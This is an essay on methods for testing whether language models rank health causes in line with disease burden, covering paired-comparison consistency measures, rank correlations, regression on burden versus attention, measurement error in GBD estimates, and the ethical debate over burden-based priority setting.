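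Models may also answer an abstract question differently from one that describes a situation. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a protocol that measures this difference for 16 values. Researchers ask a model which of two values is more important to uphold, and separately ask it to choose actions in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflict. They then compare the two resulting rankings. A health version could ask whether malaria or stroke is more important, and then ask which of two programmes a minister should fund when there is money for only one.

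### Asking about pairs

Asking a model to rank all 40 causes at once is quickest, but Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can LLMs Rank?* that the order of the items, the length of the list and the wording all affect such answers. They recommend asking about two items at a time and combining the choices into a ranking.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a procedure for measuring a model's preferences between pairs of items. For each pair, a program labels the items with two random letters, writes the question in several wordings, puts the items in both orders, and asks each version several times. It then counts how often the model chose each item. Because each item appears first equally often, a model that always chose the first item would show no preference instead of a false one. Forty causes form 780 pairs, so four wordings,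 two orders and five repeats would take 31,200 requests for each of the three questions.

The procedure forces a choice and discards answers the program cannot parse. A health test should also let the model answer that two burdens are tied, and record how often it does, because some burdens are too close to rank.

Choices between pairs can contradict one another. If a model chooses malaria over diabetes, diabetes over falls, and falls over malaria, no ranking can agree with all three choices. Pokharel and colleagues count these circular triples and convert the count into a coefficient of consistency, written ζ (zeta):

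ζ = 1 − circular triples found / largest possible number of circular triples

Suppose a model chooses stroke over the four other causes, chooses everything else over hearing loss, and makes circular choices among malaria, diabetes and falls. One of the ten possible triples is then circular. Five causes can produce at most five circular triples, so ζ = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. For long lists, ζ is approximately 1 minus four times the share of triples that are circular, so a model that chose at random, making about a quarter of them circular, would score about 0.

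Pokharel and colleagues asked three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which of two households seeking homeless services was more vulnerable and which of two emergency patients to treat first. Each model judged a random 40% of the pairs, and the researchers built a ranking from its choices. They repeated this with another random 40% and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical. The table gives the results for 698 families and 500 emergency patients.

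| Model | Families, ζ | Families, τ | Patients, ζ | Patients, τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 0.815 | 0.885 | 0.839 | 0.896 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.793 | 0.930 | 0.819 | 0.897 |

For families, Qwen's choices contradicted each other most often, with about 5% of triples circular compared with 3% for Llama, but its rankings changed least between runs. A researcher who checked only one of these measures could therefore choose the wrong model. For emergency patients, the models' rankings were almost equally stable. If rankings vary because too few pairs were compared, adding pairs will help, but it will not remove contradictions between choices.

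Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure can detect a consistent bias. A model that ranked diseases only by how often people mention them could score a perfect 1 on both.

It also matters which causes the circles contain. A circle of malaria, congenital anomalies and hearing loss is harmless, since their burdens are nearly equal, but one that includes ischaemic heart disease is not. Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of circular triples stayed about the same as the list grew, and concluded that contradictions were not concentrated among similar cases. That conclusion does not follow, because they drew the shorter lists at random from the longer ones, and a random draw leaves the expected share of circular triples unchanged regardless of why they occur.

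Asking the models for a brief explanation made their choices more consistent. But the explanation sometimes argued for the opposite of the stated choice, so the researchers had another model work out the final decision. A health test would need a rule for such answers before testing began.

### Estimates that do not add up

If a model gives figures instead of a ranking, a researcher can check whether they are consistent, because the figures for the parts should add up to the figure for the total. In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) did this with census tracts, which are small US census districts, in the county that includes Chicago. They asked models for the population of each tract and, in separate requests, for the populations of the block groups that make it up.

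In a first study of 30 tracts, the sum of a model's block-group estimates differed from its own tract estimate by a median of 12.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 12.6% for Grok 4.7. Some of this gap is random variation, since a model gives different answers when asked twice. In a simulation, a model whose underlying estimates added up perfectly but whose answers varied as much from run to run had a gap of only about 5–6%. With more reasoning, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers varied less from run to run but added up no better.

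A second study of 300 tracts included 60 that contain a single block group, so the tract and the block group are the same area. The study's three models gave median estimates 17%, 27% and 29% lower when the question called the area a block group. This is probably because models give estimates closer to the typical size for that kind of area when they are uncertain. If every block group gets a similar estimate, the total grows with the number of block groups. In tracts with six or seven block groups, the block-group estimates added up to 24–44% more than the models' estimates for the whole tract.

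The GBD's levels fit together in the same way, so a similar error could distort a health test. Suppose ten cancers cause 2 million DALYs each, and a model's estimate always falls halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between the true figure and a typical value of 10 million. It would estimate about 4.5 million for each cancer, or 45 million in all, but its estimate for the ten as a group would be about 14 million. The true total is 20 million, so the same model would seem to overrate these cancers when tested on each one and underrate them when tested on the group.

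Asking models about the same disease under two names would directly test the frequency hypothesis. "Ischaemic heart disease" and "coronary heart disease" are the same condition with the same burden, but people use one name more often than the other. If models consistently gave the more common name a higher priority across many such pairs, burden could not explain the difference.

When Shah and colleagues asked models about a census tract and its block groups in one request, the block-group estimates nearly always added up to the tract total, because the models chose a total and divided it. The block-group estimates also usually became less accurate. A budget question likewise has the model divide a total, so a budget that adds up isn't evidence of good judgment. A more useful check is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of each cause's budget share against the logarithm of its burden.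 A slope of 1 means the money is proportional to burden, and a slope of 0 means burden has no effect on the shares.

The form of the answer requested can affect a model's measured error. When Jhang asked models for several estimates with a weight for each, three measures of error were 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points higher than when the models gave estimates alone. Using the weights to average the estimates changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the increase came from asking for weights. A researcher who compares models should therefore ask all of them for answers in the same form.

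### Recalling a table or making a judgment

A model may rank stroke above malaria because it has memorized a GBD table and repeats its order. Such a model would score very well, but its score would be weak evidence of how it would do on diseases, places or years that the published tables do not cover.

Exact figures are one sign of recall. If a model gives 193 million DALYs for ischaemic heart disease, the GBD 2023 figure, it has probably memorised that number. Shah and colleagues found that three models gave the exact 2020 population of the whole county every time they were asked, but for individual tracts, at most 3 of about 890 answers matched the census. Recalled figures also sum to their totals, which estimates often fail to do.

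Newly revised figures provide another test, because a model cannot have learned a number published after its training ended. NDTV's *Top 10 Leading Causes Of Death* (2024) gives WHO's earlier estimate of 8.8 million COVID-19 deaths in 2021, and Anderson reports the October 2026 revision to 9.4 million. A model without web access that answers 8.8 million is probably repeating the older estimate.

Testing whether a model's judgments of importance depend on burden requires a burden estimate that was revised enough to change those judgments. The much higher estimate for lead exposure in GBD 2023 is a good candidate. A researcher could ask a model trained before GBD 2023 how important lead exposure is, show it the new estimate, and ask again. If the model judges by burden, it should rate lead as more important the second time. If it doesn't, it may be relying on something else, or it may have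 a good reason to doubt the revision.

A researcher could ask a model to rank diseases in an invented country, which has no published table for the model to recall. The prompt would describe each disease by its deaths, the ages at death, the number of people living with it and how severe it is. In one version, COPD might cause three times the burden of breast cancer. A second version would keep the figures but swap the names. A model that judged only by the harm described would reverse its ranking. If it ranked breast cancer first both times, the name would have affected its ranking more than a threefold difference in burden.

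A disease's name also suggests how treatable it is, so the descriptions should state that too. Even then, a model might use figures sensibly when the question provides them but rely on how familiar a disease is when it doesn't. Results from the invented country therefore need to be considered alongside answers about the real world.

### Measuring agreement with Spearman's correlation

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), summarises how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is:

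ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of causes. The table applies the formula to six causes, using real burdens from GBD 2023 and an invented model's ranking of the causes by importance.

| Cause | DALYs, millions | Rank by burden | Invented model's rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 193 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
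| Stroke | 157 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| COPD | 74.9 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Falls | 74.3 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Lung cancer | 46.7 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| HIV/AIDS | 45.1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The squared rank differences sum to 22, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − (6 × 22) / (6 × 35) = 0.37. COPD and falls have almost the same burden, and if falls were slightly ahead, ρ would drop to 0.31 with no change in the model's answers.

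Six causes are far too few for a test, since about a quarter of random rankings would match the burden ranking at least this well. With 40 causes, ρ for unrelated rankings would seldom fall outside the range from −0.3 to 0.3.

A single correlation also doesn't show which conditions a model ranks too high or too low. The invented model ranks two much-discussed diseases too high, and it ranks falls and COPD too low. Another model could get the same 0.37 from errors unrelated to how much each condition is discussed.

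### Separating burden from attention

A regression with both burden and attention can tell these two models apart:

m = βb + γa

Here m is the model's score for a cause, such as one calculated from its paired choices, b is the logarithm of the cause's burden, and a is the logarithm of the attention it receives. The formula leaves out a constant and random error. The coefficient β (beta) measures how much the score rises with burden when attention stays the same, and γ (gamma) measures how much it rises with attention when burden stays the same.

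A positive γ indicates that attention is driving the ranking. Suppose β is 0.6, γ is 0.3 and the logarithms are to base 10. Ten times as much text about a disease then raises its score by 0.3, as much as if its burden were 10^(0.3/0.6), or about 3.2, times as large. Expressing γ as an equivalent change in burden makes it easier to decide in advance how large an effect would matter.

Running the regression separately for each question helps explain the effect. If γ is positive for the factual question, the model's burden estimates are wrong. For the importance question, the researcher can replace the GBD's burden figures with the model's own DALY estimates. If γ then falls to nearly zero, attention probably influences the model's priorities through errors in those estimates. If γ stays positive, the model seems to give well-known diseases more priority than its own estimates justify.

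The best measure of attention would be a count of mentions in the training corpus, but this is possible only for models with published training data. For other models, researchers would have to count papers or news stories. These two counts need separate terms because research and news coverage differ from disease burden in different ways. Random errors in the counts usually bias the estimate of γ toward zero, so a small estimate may reflect a poor measure of attention.

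A positive γ does not prove that the amount of text causes the preference. People may write more about infectious or treatable diseases, and a model could favour those diseases for the same reasons. Adding such features to the regression would help, as would the experiments with swapped names.

### What errors in the burden estimates do

Random errors in the GBD lower a model's score even if the model knows the true burdens. How much they lower it depends on λ (lambda), the share of the variance in estimated burden that is real:

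λ = variance of true burden / (variance of true burden + variance of errors)

observed correlation = true correlation × √λ

The formula applies to an ordinary correlation between logarithms and is only approximate for ranks. It also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true burdens and to the model's answers.

The length of the list makes a large difference, as two examples in base-10 logarithms show. Suppose that across the full list of causes, the standard deviation is 1 for true burdens and 0.04 for the errors. Then λ = 1 / (1 + 0.0016), or about 0.998, and the errors have almost no effect on the correlation. Even if the errors had a standard deviation of 0.2, λ would be 0.96.

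Among the 20 largest causes, burdens are much closer together. With a spread of 0.2 and an error of 0.1, λ = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. The observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by √0.8, or about 0.89, so a true correlation of 0.90 would appear as 0.80.

The second illustration is fairly realistic. The published DALYs for the 20 largest causes have a spread of about 0.20. If an uncertainty interval spans about four standard deviations, the intervals for these causes imply a typical error of about 0.06. An error of 0.1 leaves some room for mistakes that the intervals omit.

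If λ is 0.8, a model that gave the true burden of every cause would score only 0.89, while one that had memorised the GBD table would score 1 because it would repeat the table's errors. Among the largest causes, a nearly perfect score is therefore more likely to reflect recall of the table than better knowledge of the true burdens.

### How errors can create a false attention effect

Errors in the burden estimates can also make γ positive when attention has no influence on the model. Because burden and attention are correlated, attention carries some information about true burden that an imperfect estimate misses. The regression then attributes part of burden's effect to attention.

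To calculate the size of the false effect, first divide true burden into a part that attention predicts and a remainder, u:

b = πa + u

Here π is the slope of burden on attention, not the number 3.14. Suppose the model responds only to burden, so m = βb = βπa + βu. The researcher sees the estimated burden, b + e, where e is the error. Among causes with equal attention, these estimates differ by u + e. Let λu be the share of that variance that is real:

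λu = variance of u / (variance of u + variance of e)

The best guess of u is then λu × (estimated burden − πa). Putting this guess in place of u gives:

m = βλu × (estimated burden) + βπ(1 − λu) × a

The false attention effect is therefore βπ(1 − λu). With the illustrative values β = 1, π = 0.5 and λu = 0.8, it is 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The errors also reduce the coefficient on burden from 1 to 0.8. A tenfold increase in attention would then seem to affect the model's priorities as much as a 1.33-fold increase in burden (10^(0.10/0.8)), although attention has no effect on them.

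λu is lower than λ whenever attention and burden are related, because holding attention fixed removes some of the real differences in burden but none of the errors. Suppose attention predicts 36% of the real variance. Among the 20 largest causes in the illustration, λu is then 0.0256 / (0.0256 + 0.01) = 0.72, compared with 0.80 for λ. With the same β and π, the false effect is 0.14. Across the full list it is only about 0.001, or 0.03 if the error is 0.2. The researcher should therefore estimate γ from causes of all sizes, not just the largest.

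### When the errors depend on attention

The calculation changes if the GBD's errors themselves depend on attention, as they might if researchers miss many deaths from neglected diseases. Let δ (delta) be the amount by which the logarithm of the GBD estimate rises with attention when true burden stays the same. The coefficient that the regression gives to attention becomes:

estimated γ = true γ + βπ(1 − λu) − βλuδ

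If the GBD favours well-studied diseases, δ is positive and the last term can hide a real effect. Suppose β = 1, π = 0.5 and λu = 0.8, as before, but the true γ is 0.10 and δ is 0.25. The estimate is then 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0. The regression shows no effect even though the model favours diseases with more text, because the benchmark favours them too.

If the GBD instead overestimates the burden of neglected diseases relative to others, δ is negative and the false effect grows. With no true effect and δ at −0.125, the estimate would be 0.20 rather than 0.10.

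The researcher cannot calculate δ from the model's answers or from the GBD alone, but can work out how large it would have to be to overturn a result. If the regression gives a γ of 0.30, random error accounts for 0.10 of it under the same illustrative values. To explain the other 0.20, δ would have to be −0.25, meaning that the GBD's estimates fall by 44% relative to the truth for every tenfold increase in attention. Anyone who finds that implausible has reason to believe at least part of the effect is real.

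### Using WHO as a yardstick

A practical way to judge a mismatch is to compare it with the disagreement between WHO and the GBD. As a small trial, we can compare their estimates of deaths in 2023 from six causes: ischaemic heart disease, stroke, COPD, lower respiratory infections, COVID-19 and HIV/AIDS. Both sets of estimates rank the first four in that order. WHO ranks COVID-19 above HIV/AIDS, but the GBD attributes slightly more deaths to HIV/AIDS. Swapping two adjacent ranks gives a sum of squared rank differences of 2, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94.

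A proper measure of how far the WHO and GBD rankings differ would use DALYs and cover every cause on the test's list. The researcher would first have to match the categories, for example by combining WHO's separate entry for preterm birth complications with its other newborn conditions. If the two rankings then had a correlation of 0.95, a model with a correlation of 0.93 with the GBD would differ from it hardly more than WHO does, which would not justify claiming a mismatch. A correlation of 0.70 with both rankings would justify the claim, provided that the model's ranking stayed much the same when the prompt was reworded or repeated.

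This yardstick could be too lenient or too strict. If WHO and the GBD had independent errors of equal size, the correlation between their figures would equal λ. With λ at 0.8, a model whose answers were all correct would correlate with the GBD at 0.89, so matching WHO's 0.80 would be an easy target. But WHO and the GBD share many data sources, so their figures may agree more closely than their accuracy justifies, and a model could fall short of 0.95 because it is right where both of them are wrong.

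For an individual pair of causes, a researcher could count a reversed order as an error only if WHO and the GBD agree on the order and the GBD's uncertainty intervals do not overlap. Judged by deaths in 2023, ranking COVID-19 above stroke would count as an error, but ranking it above HIV/AIDS would not.

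## Should health priorities follow burden at all?

A mismatch between a model's priorities and disease burden, even when measured precisely, does not show that the priorities are wrong. A government may have good reasons to spend more on a smaller problem than on a larger one. Health economists and philosophers have argued about those reasons since the first GBD study, and their arguments are useful for deciding which departures from burden should count against a model.

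### The case for following burden

The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a "fair-share principle", under which each disease should receive research in proportion to the suffering it causes, leaving aside how likely the research is to succeed. In *On the unfairness of the "fair-share principle" for health research*, Wang (2025) rejects the principle but finds versions of it in many studies of research funding, including the one by Gillum and colleagues.

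If one disease causes the loss of ten times as many healthy years as another, and the two are otherwise alike, it is hard to justify spending the same on both. Following burden would also help people with little political influence. Kitcher's main concern was that research neglected diseases of the poor, such as malaria and tuberculosis.

Dividing money exactly in proportion to burden prevents the most DALYs only under a stronger and more specific assumption, such as that doubling the money spent on any disease always removes the same share of its burden. Under that assumption, if one disease causes 80 million DALYs and another 20 million, the best split of a budget is 80% and 20%. But if every extra dollar removed the same share of burden however much people had already spent, the whole budget should go to the larger disease.

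### When the smaller burden deserves the next dollar

*Priority setting in health care* (Mooney, Irwig and Leeder, 1997) argues that governments should look for "best buys" instead of big problems. The test is whether moving a sum such as $1 million from one programme to another would increase the total benefit. The table applies this test to two invented diseases.

| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
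| Burden, DALYs a year | 10 million | 1 million |
| Current spending a year | $50 million | $10 million |
| DALYs prevented per $1 million so far, on average | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| DALYs prevented by the next $1 million | 2,000 | 7,000 |

Suppose disease A has ten times the burden of disease B but only five times the spending, and money spent on A has prevented more DALYs per dollar on average. The next $1 million should still go to B if it would prevent about 7,000 DALYs there and only 2,000 if spent on A, where the programme already reaches most of the patients it can treat cheaply. Moving $1 million from A to B would then prevent about 5,000 more DALYs. If a new drug let the next million prevent 8,000 DALYs from A, that million should go to A instead, even though neither disease's burden had changed.

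*So What?*, a framework for judging the likely impact of research, separates total burden from preventable burden, the part a new measure could remove compared with what people do now. For research, the chance of success matters too. A project with a 1% chance of removing a tenth of A's burden would prevent 10,000 DALYs a year on average, while one with a 20% chance of halving B's burden would prevent 100,000. Promising research can also be too expensive. In Wang's example, cancer scientists know what to try next but may not be able to justify the price of the radioactive materials they use.

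How much others already spend on a disease also matters. *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning* (Stürenburg, Forster and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 3.7 million aid projects by disease. Non-communicable diseases caused 59.5% of the world's DALYs but received 2.5% of disease-specific aid between 2000 and 2022. HIV/AIDS and other sexually transmitted infections caused 6% of the burden and received 34% of the aid. The researchers do not call this misallocation, partly because their data exclude spending by governments and households in the recipient countries.

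They also found that countries with a larger burden of HIV/AIDS and other sexually transmitted infections generally received more aid per person for them, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Burden is probably a better guide for comparing countries than for comparing diseases, because the available treatments differ less between two countries with the same disease than between two diseases. Even so, for skin, sense organ and musculoskeletal diseases, countries with more burden tended to receive less aid.

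### Who bears the burden, and when

The reasons so far apply even if the aim is to prevent as many DALYs as possible. Many people also care how the harm is distributed, and would help one severely ill person before several mildly ill people whose combined burden is the same. In Wang's example, back and neck pain caused 3.37% of the world's DALYs in 2019, and malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%. Under the fair-share principle, the two pairs would receive almost equal research funding, although a typical case of malaria is far worse than a typical case of back pain.

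The philosopher Joseph Millum has proposed giving extra weight to the burden of people who are worse off. This avoids the awkward result, but Millum does not say how large the extra weight should be. Rare diseases raise a related difficulty, because a person with a rare disease may lose as much health as anyone, yet a budget proportional to total burden would give each rare disease almost nothing.

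Fairness between groups can also conflict with the largest total health gain. In rich countries, programmes that help people stop smoking tend to benefit better-off smokers more than poorer ones. A government that wants to narrow the health gap between rich and poor might choose a different measure against lung cancer, even if it prevented fewer DALYs.

Current burden is also a poor guide to future epidemics. COVID-19 caused almost no burden in 2019, but preparing for such a disease would have been very valuable. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an epidemic that would cause 200 million DALYs. The expected burden is 4 million DALYs a year, though in most years the burden tables would show none of it. This reason for departing from current burden is easy to abuse, since nobody knows the true probability and a high estimate can seem plausible when the disease is frightening.

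### Williams against Murray and Lopez

The best-known attack on using burden to set priorities is *Calculating the global burden of disease* (Williams, 1999), in which the health economist Alan Williams called for a reappraisal of the whole exercise. *Disability Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Decision-Making?* (Fox-Rushby, 2002) quotes his central claim, that there is "no link, either in theory or practice" between total burden and our capacity to benefit. A health minister needs to know how much more good an extra sum would do, as in the example of diseases A and B. Williams thought this information was very scarce and wanted researchers to collect it instead of measuring burden.

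Williams conceded only that it might be unwise to spend vast sums trying to eliminate a disease that causes very little burden. But research may also aim to relieve symptoms or reduce the side effects of drugs. And a cheap, successful project on a low-burden disease may improve a population's health more than an expensive, failed project on a high-burden one.

Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez, who led the first GBD, replied in *Progress and directions in refining the Global Burden of Disease approach* (2000). In Fox-Rushby's summary, they never saw burden as the only guide to decisions, and planners had to rely on it partly because there was little evidence on cost-effectiveness. Williams answered that relying on burden could keep that evidence scarce, because money spent on burden studies is not available for evaluating treatments.

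Mathers, Ezzati and Lopez (2007) point out in *Measuring the Burden of Neglected Tropical Diseases* that the GBD estimates the burden of every cause, including those with poor data, so that planners do not assume a disease is harmless because data on it are lacking. The DALY also gives economists a common unit for comparing the effects of different treatments.

Williams was right that a burden ranking alone cannot show where the next dollar should go, and Murray and Lopez did not claim that it could. But the estimates are more useful than Williams allowed, because they can help people choose which treatments to evaluate, and a large burden with no known remedy is a reason to look for one. The two sides were partly answering different questions, one about how large a problem is and the other about what to do next. A test that asks a language model only which disease is "most important" makes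 it easy to confuse these questions again.

### Does the DALY measure health or judge its value?

A DALY ranking may already reflect someone's priorities. The original GBD gave each year of healthy life a weight that depended on age, rising from zero at birth to a peak at 25 and then declining. Its designers argued that society depends more on people of some ages than others. They also discounted future years by 3% a year, so a year of life lost 23 years from now counted about half as much as one lost today.

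Mathers and colleagues give one reason for discounting future health. If it counts in full, a research project with any chance of eradicating a disease could produce benefits that never end, so a government should spend its entire health budget on such projects and nothing on today's patients.

Together, the two rules changed which deaths counted most. With them, a death in infancy counted as 33 DALYs and a death between the ages of five and 20 as about 36. Without them, an infant's death counts as more than 80 DALYs, nearly 20 more than a death at 20. GBD researchers dropped both rules in the 2010 round and began to describe the DALY as strictly a measure of health.

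Mathers and colleagues note that critics have concentrated on such choices, although uncertainty about how many people are ill or dying, especially in Africa, probably matters more for setting priorities. Beyond age weights and discounting, the DALY also involves other value choices. Schroeder, in *Value choices in summary measures of population health*, identifies at least eight across various versions of the measure, using a strict test that counts a feature only if researchers adopted it for ethical reasons. Under this test, an economist who discounts a vaccine's benefits at 3% because a cheap cure may soon replace it is making a forecast, while one who uses the same rate because we owe more to people alive today is making an ethical judgment.

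Several features of the GBD meet this test:

- **Life expectancy.** The designers chose a single worldwide standard out of fairness, so that a woman's death at 40 would not count for less in Kigali than in Paris. The 2010 round also removed a 2.5-year difference between the sexes, partly on the ground that society should have the same aspirations for men's health as for women's.
- **Several conditions at once.** The first GBD added a person's disability weights together instead of multiplying the remaining health, because Murray thought it unfair to count blindness for less when it affected someone who was already disabled.
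- **Grouping.** The GBD researchers grouped causes by their significance for public health programmes. In the 2010 list, lung cancer was the highest-ranked cancer, at 22nd. All cancers together would have ranked first.

Schroeder does not count every use of equal weights as a value choice. Someone who measures the floor area of several flats need not believe that a square foot of cupboard is worth as much as a square foot of kitchen. They make that judgment only if they choose a flat by area alone. Similarly, researchers can count a year at age 20 and a year at age 90 equally without claiming that the two matter equally, but a minister who sets priorities by DALYs alone does treat them as equal.

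A model's answers could therefore agree with every GBD figure and still reasonably give children priority over the old. The factual question also needs careful wording. "Which causes more DALYs, according to GBD 2023?" has a definite answer because the GBD sets the rules for counting. If the question is "Which does more damage to health?", some of those rules are left open, and a model may reasonably apply different ones and give a different answer.

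### How experts use burden in practice

When experts set priorities, they usually treat burden as one consideration among several. In 2025 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and medicine, examined whether investment in new treatments matches need. National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) defines underinvestment by three conditions, all of which must hold:

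1. The disease has a high burden.
2. Existing treatments do not deal with that burden adequately.
3. Current investment in new treatments is too small to meet the remaining need.

A large burden meets only the first condition. Depression and schizophrenia also meet the second, because most of the many approved drugs bring only modest improvement. HIV is more complicated because preventive drugs are more than 99% effective when people take them as prescribed, but fewer than a quarter of the 1.2 million Americans who could benefit receive a prescription. Reducing much of the remaining burden therefore depends more on better access, or on drugs that are easier to take, than on more effective drugs.

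The committee declined to recommend a single measure of mismatch, because every measure of burden involves ethical judgments. It wanted to consider the harm to each patient as well as the total, so that rare but devastating diseases would not be overlooked. It also called for forecasts of future burden, including the risk of pandemics, since new treatments take years to develop.

Experts' criteria depend on what they are ranking. *Prioritisation processes for programme implementation and evaluation in public health* reviewed published prioritisation exercises. All eight that ranked diseases or risk factors used burden as a criterion, and none used cost-effectiveness. Of the 24 that ranked programmes or policies, 20 considered effect on health. This difference is sensible because a disease has no cost-effectiveness until someone proposes a way to treat or prevent it. A language model might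 likewise follow burden when asked about diseases and depart from it when asked about programmes, without being inconsistent.

Burden can be one of several criteria for setting health priorities. For *Research priorities for data science and artificial intelligence in global health* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 51 experts scored 155 research ideas on five criteria: feasibility, potential effect on disease burden, potential to transform the field, ease of putting the results into practice, and equity. *Ideometrics* describes the standard method for such exercises. Experts give each idea 1, 0.5 or 0 points on each criterion, and the organisers average the points and can then give some criteria more weight than others.

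The ranking of ideas can depend on how the criteria are weighted. Suppose one idea scores 0.9 for its effect on burden and 0.6 on each of the other four criteria, while another scores 0.5 for burden and 0.8 on each of the others. With equal weights, the second idea ranks higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If burden counts for half of the total, the first ranks higher, by 0.75 to 0.65.

The highest-ranked ideas, such as using AI to predict outbreaks, concerned epidemics. That could reflect a sound concern about threats that current burden leaves out, or the prominence of COVID-19 in recent years. Experts from poorer countries prioritized infection control and fair access to diagnosis, while those from richer countries prioritized infrastructure and climate-related analysis. Even careful experts therefore don't provide a single correct ranking to replace burden as a benchmark.

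### Telling an error from a defensible departure

A model that ranks HIV/AIDS above falls by DALYs is making an error, but the same ranking may be defensible as a judgment of importance. Researchers can test the reason the model gives for it.

Suppose the model says it favours HIV/AIDS because the disease is infectious and could spread again. It should then also favour other infections, including ones people seldom write about, over non-infectious conditions with a similar burden. The most useful pairs are those in which the stated reason and fame favour different conditions, such as an obscure infection and a well-known cancer. If the model chooses the infection in 18 of 20 such pairs, its stated reason explains its choices better than fame does. If it chooses the cancer in 18 of them and gives a new reason each time, the original reason probably did not determine its answer.

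Researchers can also vary the facts they give a model. If they describe a country where HIV is no longer spreading, a model that prioritizes HIV because it could resurge should give HIV less priority there.

A sceptic can object that a judge can defend almost any ranking after the fact, because there are half a dozen respectable reasons to choose from. Someone who ranks HIV/AIDS above falls can point to the risk of resurgence, and someone who ranks it below can point to the money it already receives. Language models write such defences easily, and Pokharel and colleagues found that the models' explanations may even contradict their choices.

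The best answer is to fix the criterion before seeing the model's ranking. Expert panels already do this. *Setting research priorities for global respiratory medicine* describes a team that agreed on ten criteria before its members scored 37 proposals. To evaluate a model, researchers would write down which reasons count, how they will measure each one, and how far each can move a disease up or down the ranking.

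For example, they might decide that a deadly infection can count for up to 1.5 times its DALYs. HIV/AIDS would then count for about 68 million instead of 45.1 million. That is still below the 74.3 million for falls, so being a deadly infection could not justify ranking it above them. If they allowed a factor of two, HIV/AIDS would count for about 90 million and could rank above falls. But malaria would then count for 103 million, and a model that applied the same rule would have to rank it above falls and diabetes.

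Researchers can also let the model choose the criterion. Before showing it any disease names, they ask how much weight it would give to burden, severity, cost-effectiveness and the risk of epidemics. They then calculate a ranking from those weights, using outside data wherever possible because the model's own severity ratings could also depend on how well known a disease is. If the model actually ranks the most written-about diseases higher than those weights imply, its chosen criteria do not explain the difference.

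A criterion chosen in advance can still be wrong. If researchers left out cost-effectiveness, they would penalise a model for making the kind of judgment that Williams wanted from health ministers. They could instead publish several reasonable criteria in advance and count a ranking as a fault only if it fits none of them. The list would have to be short, because with enough criteria every ranking would fit one.
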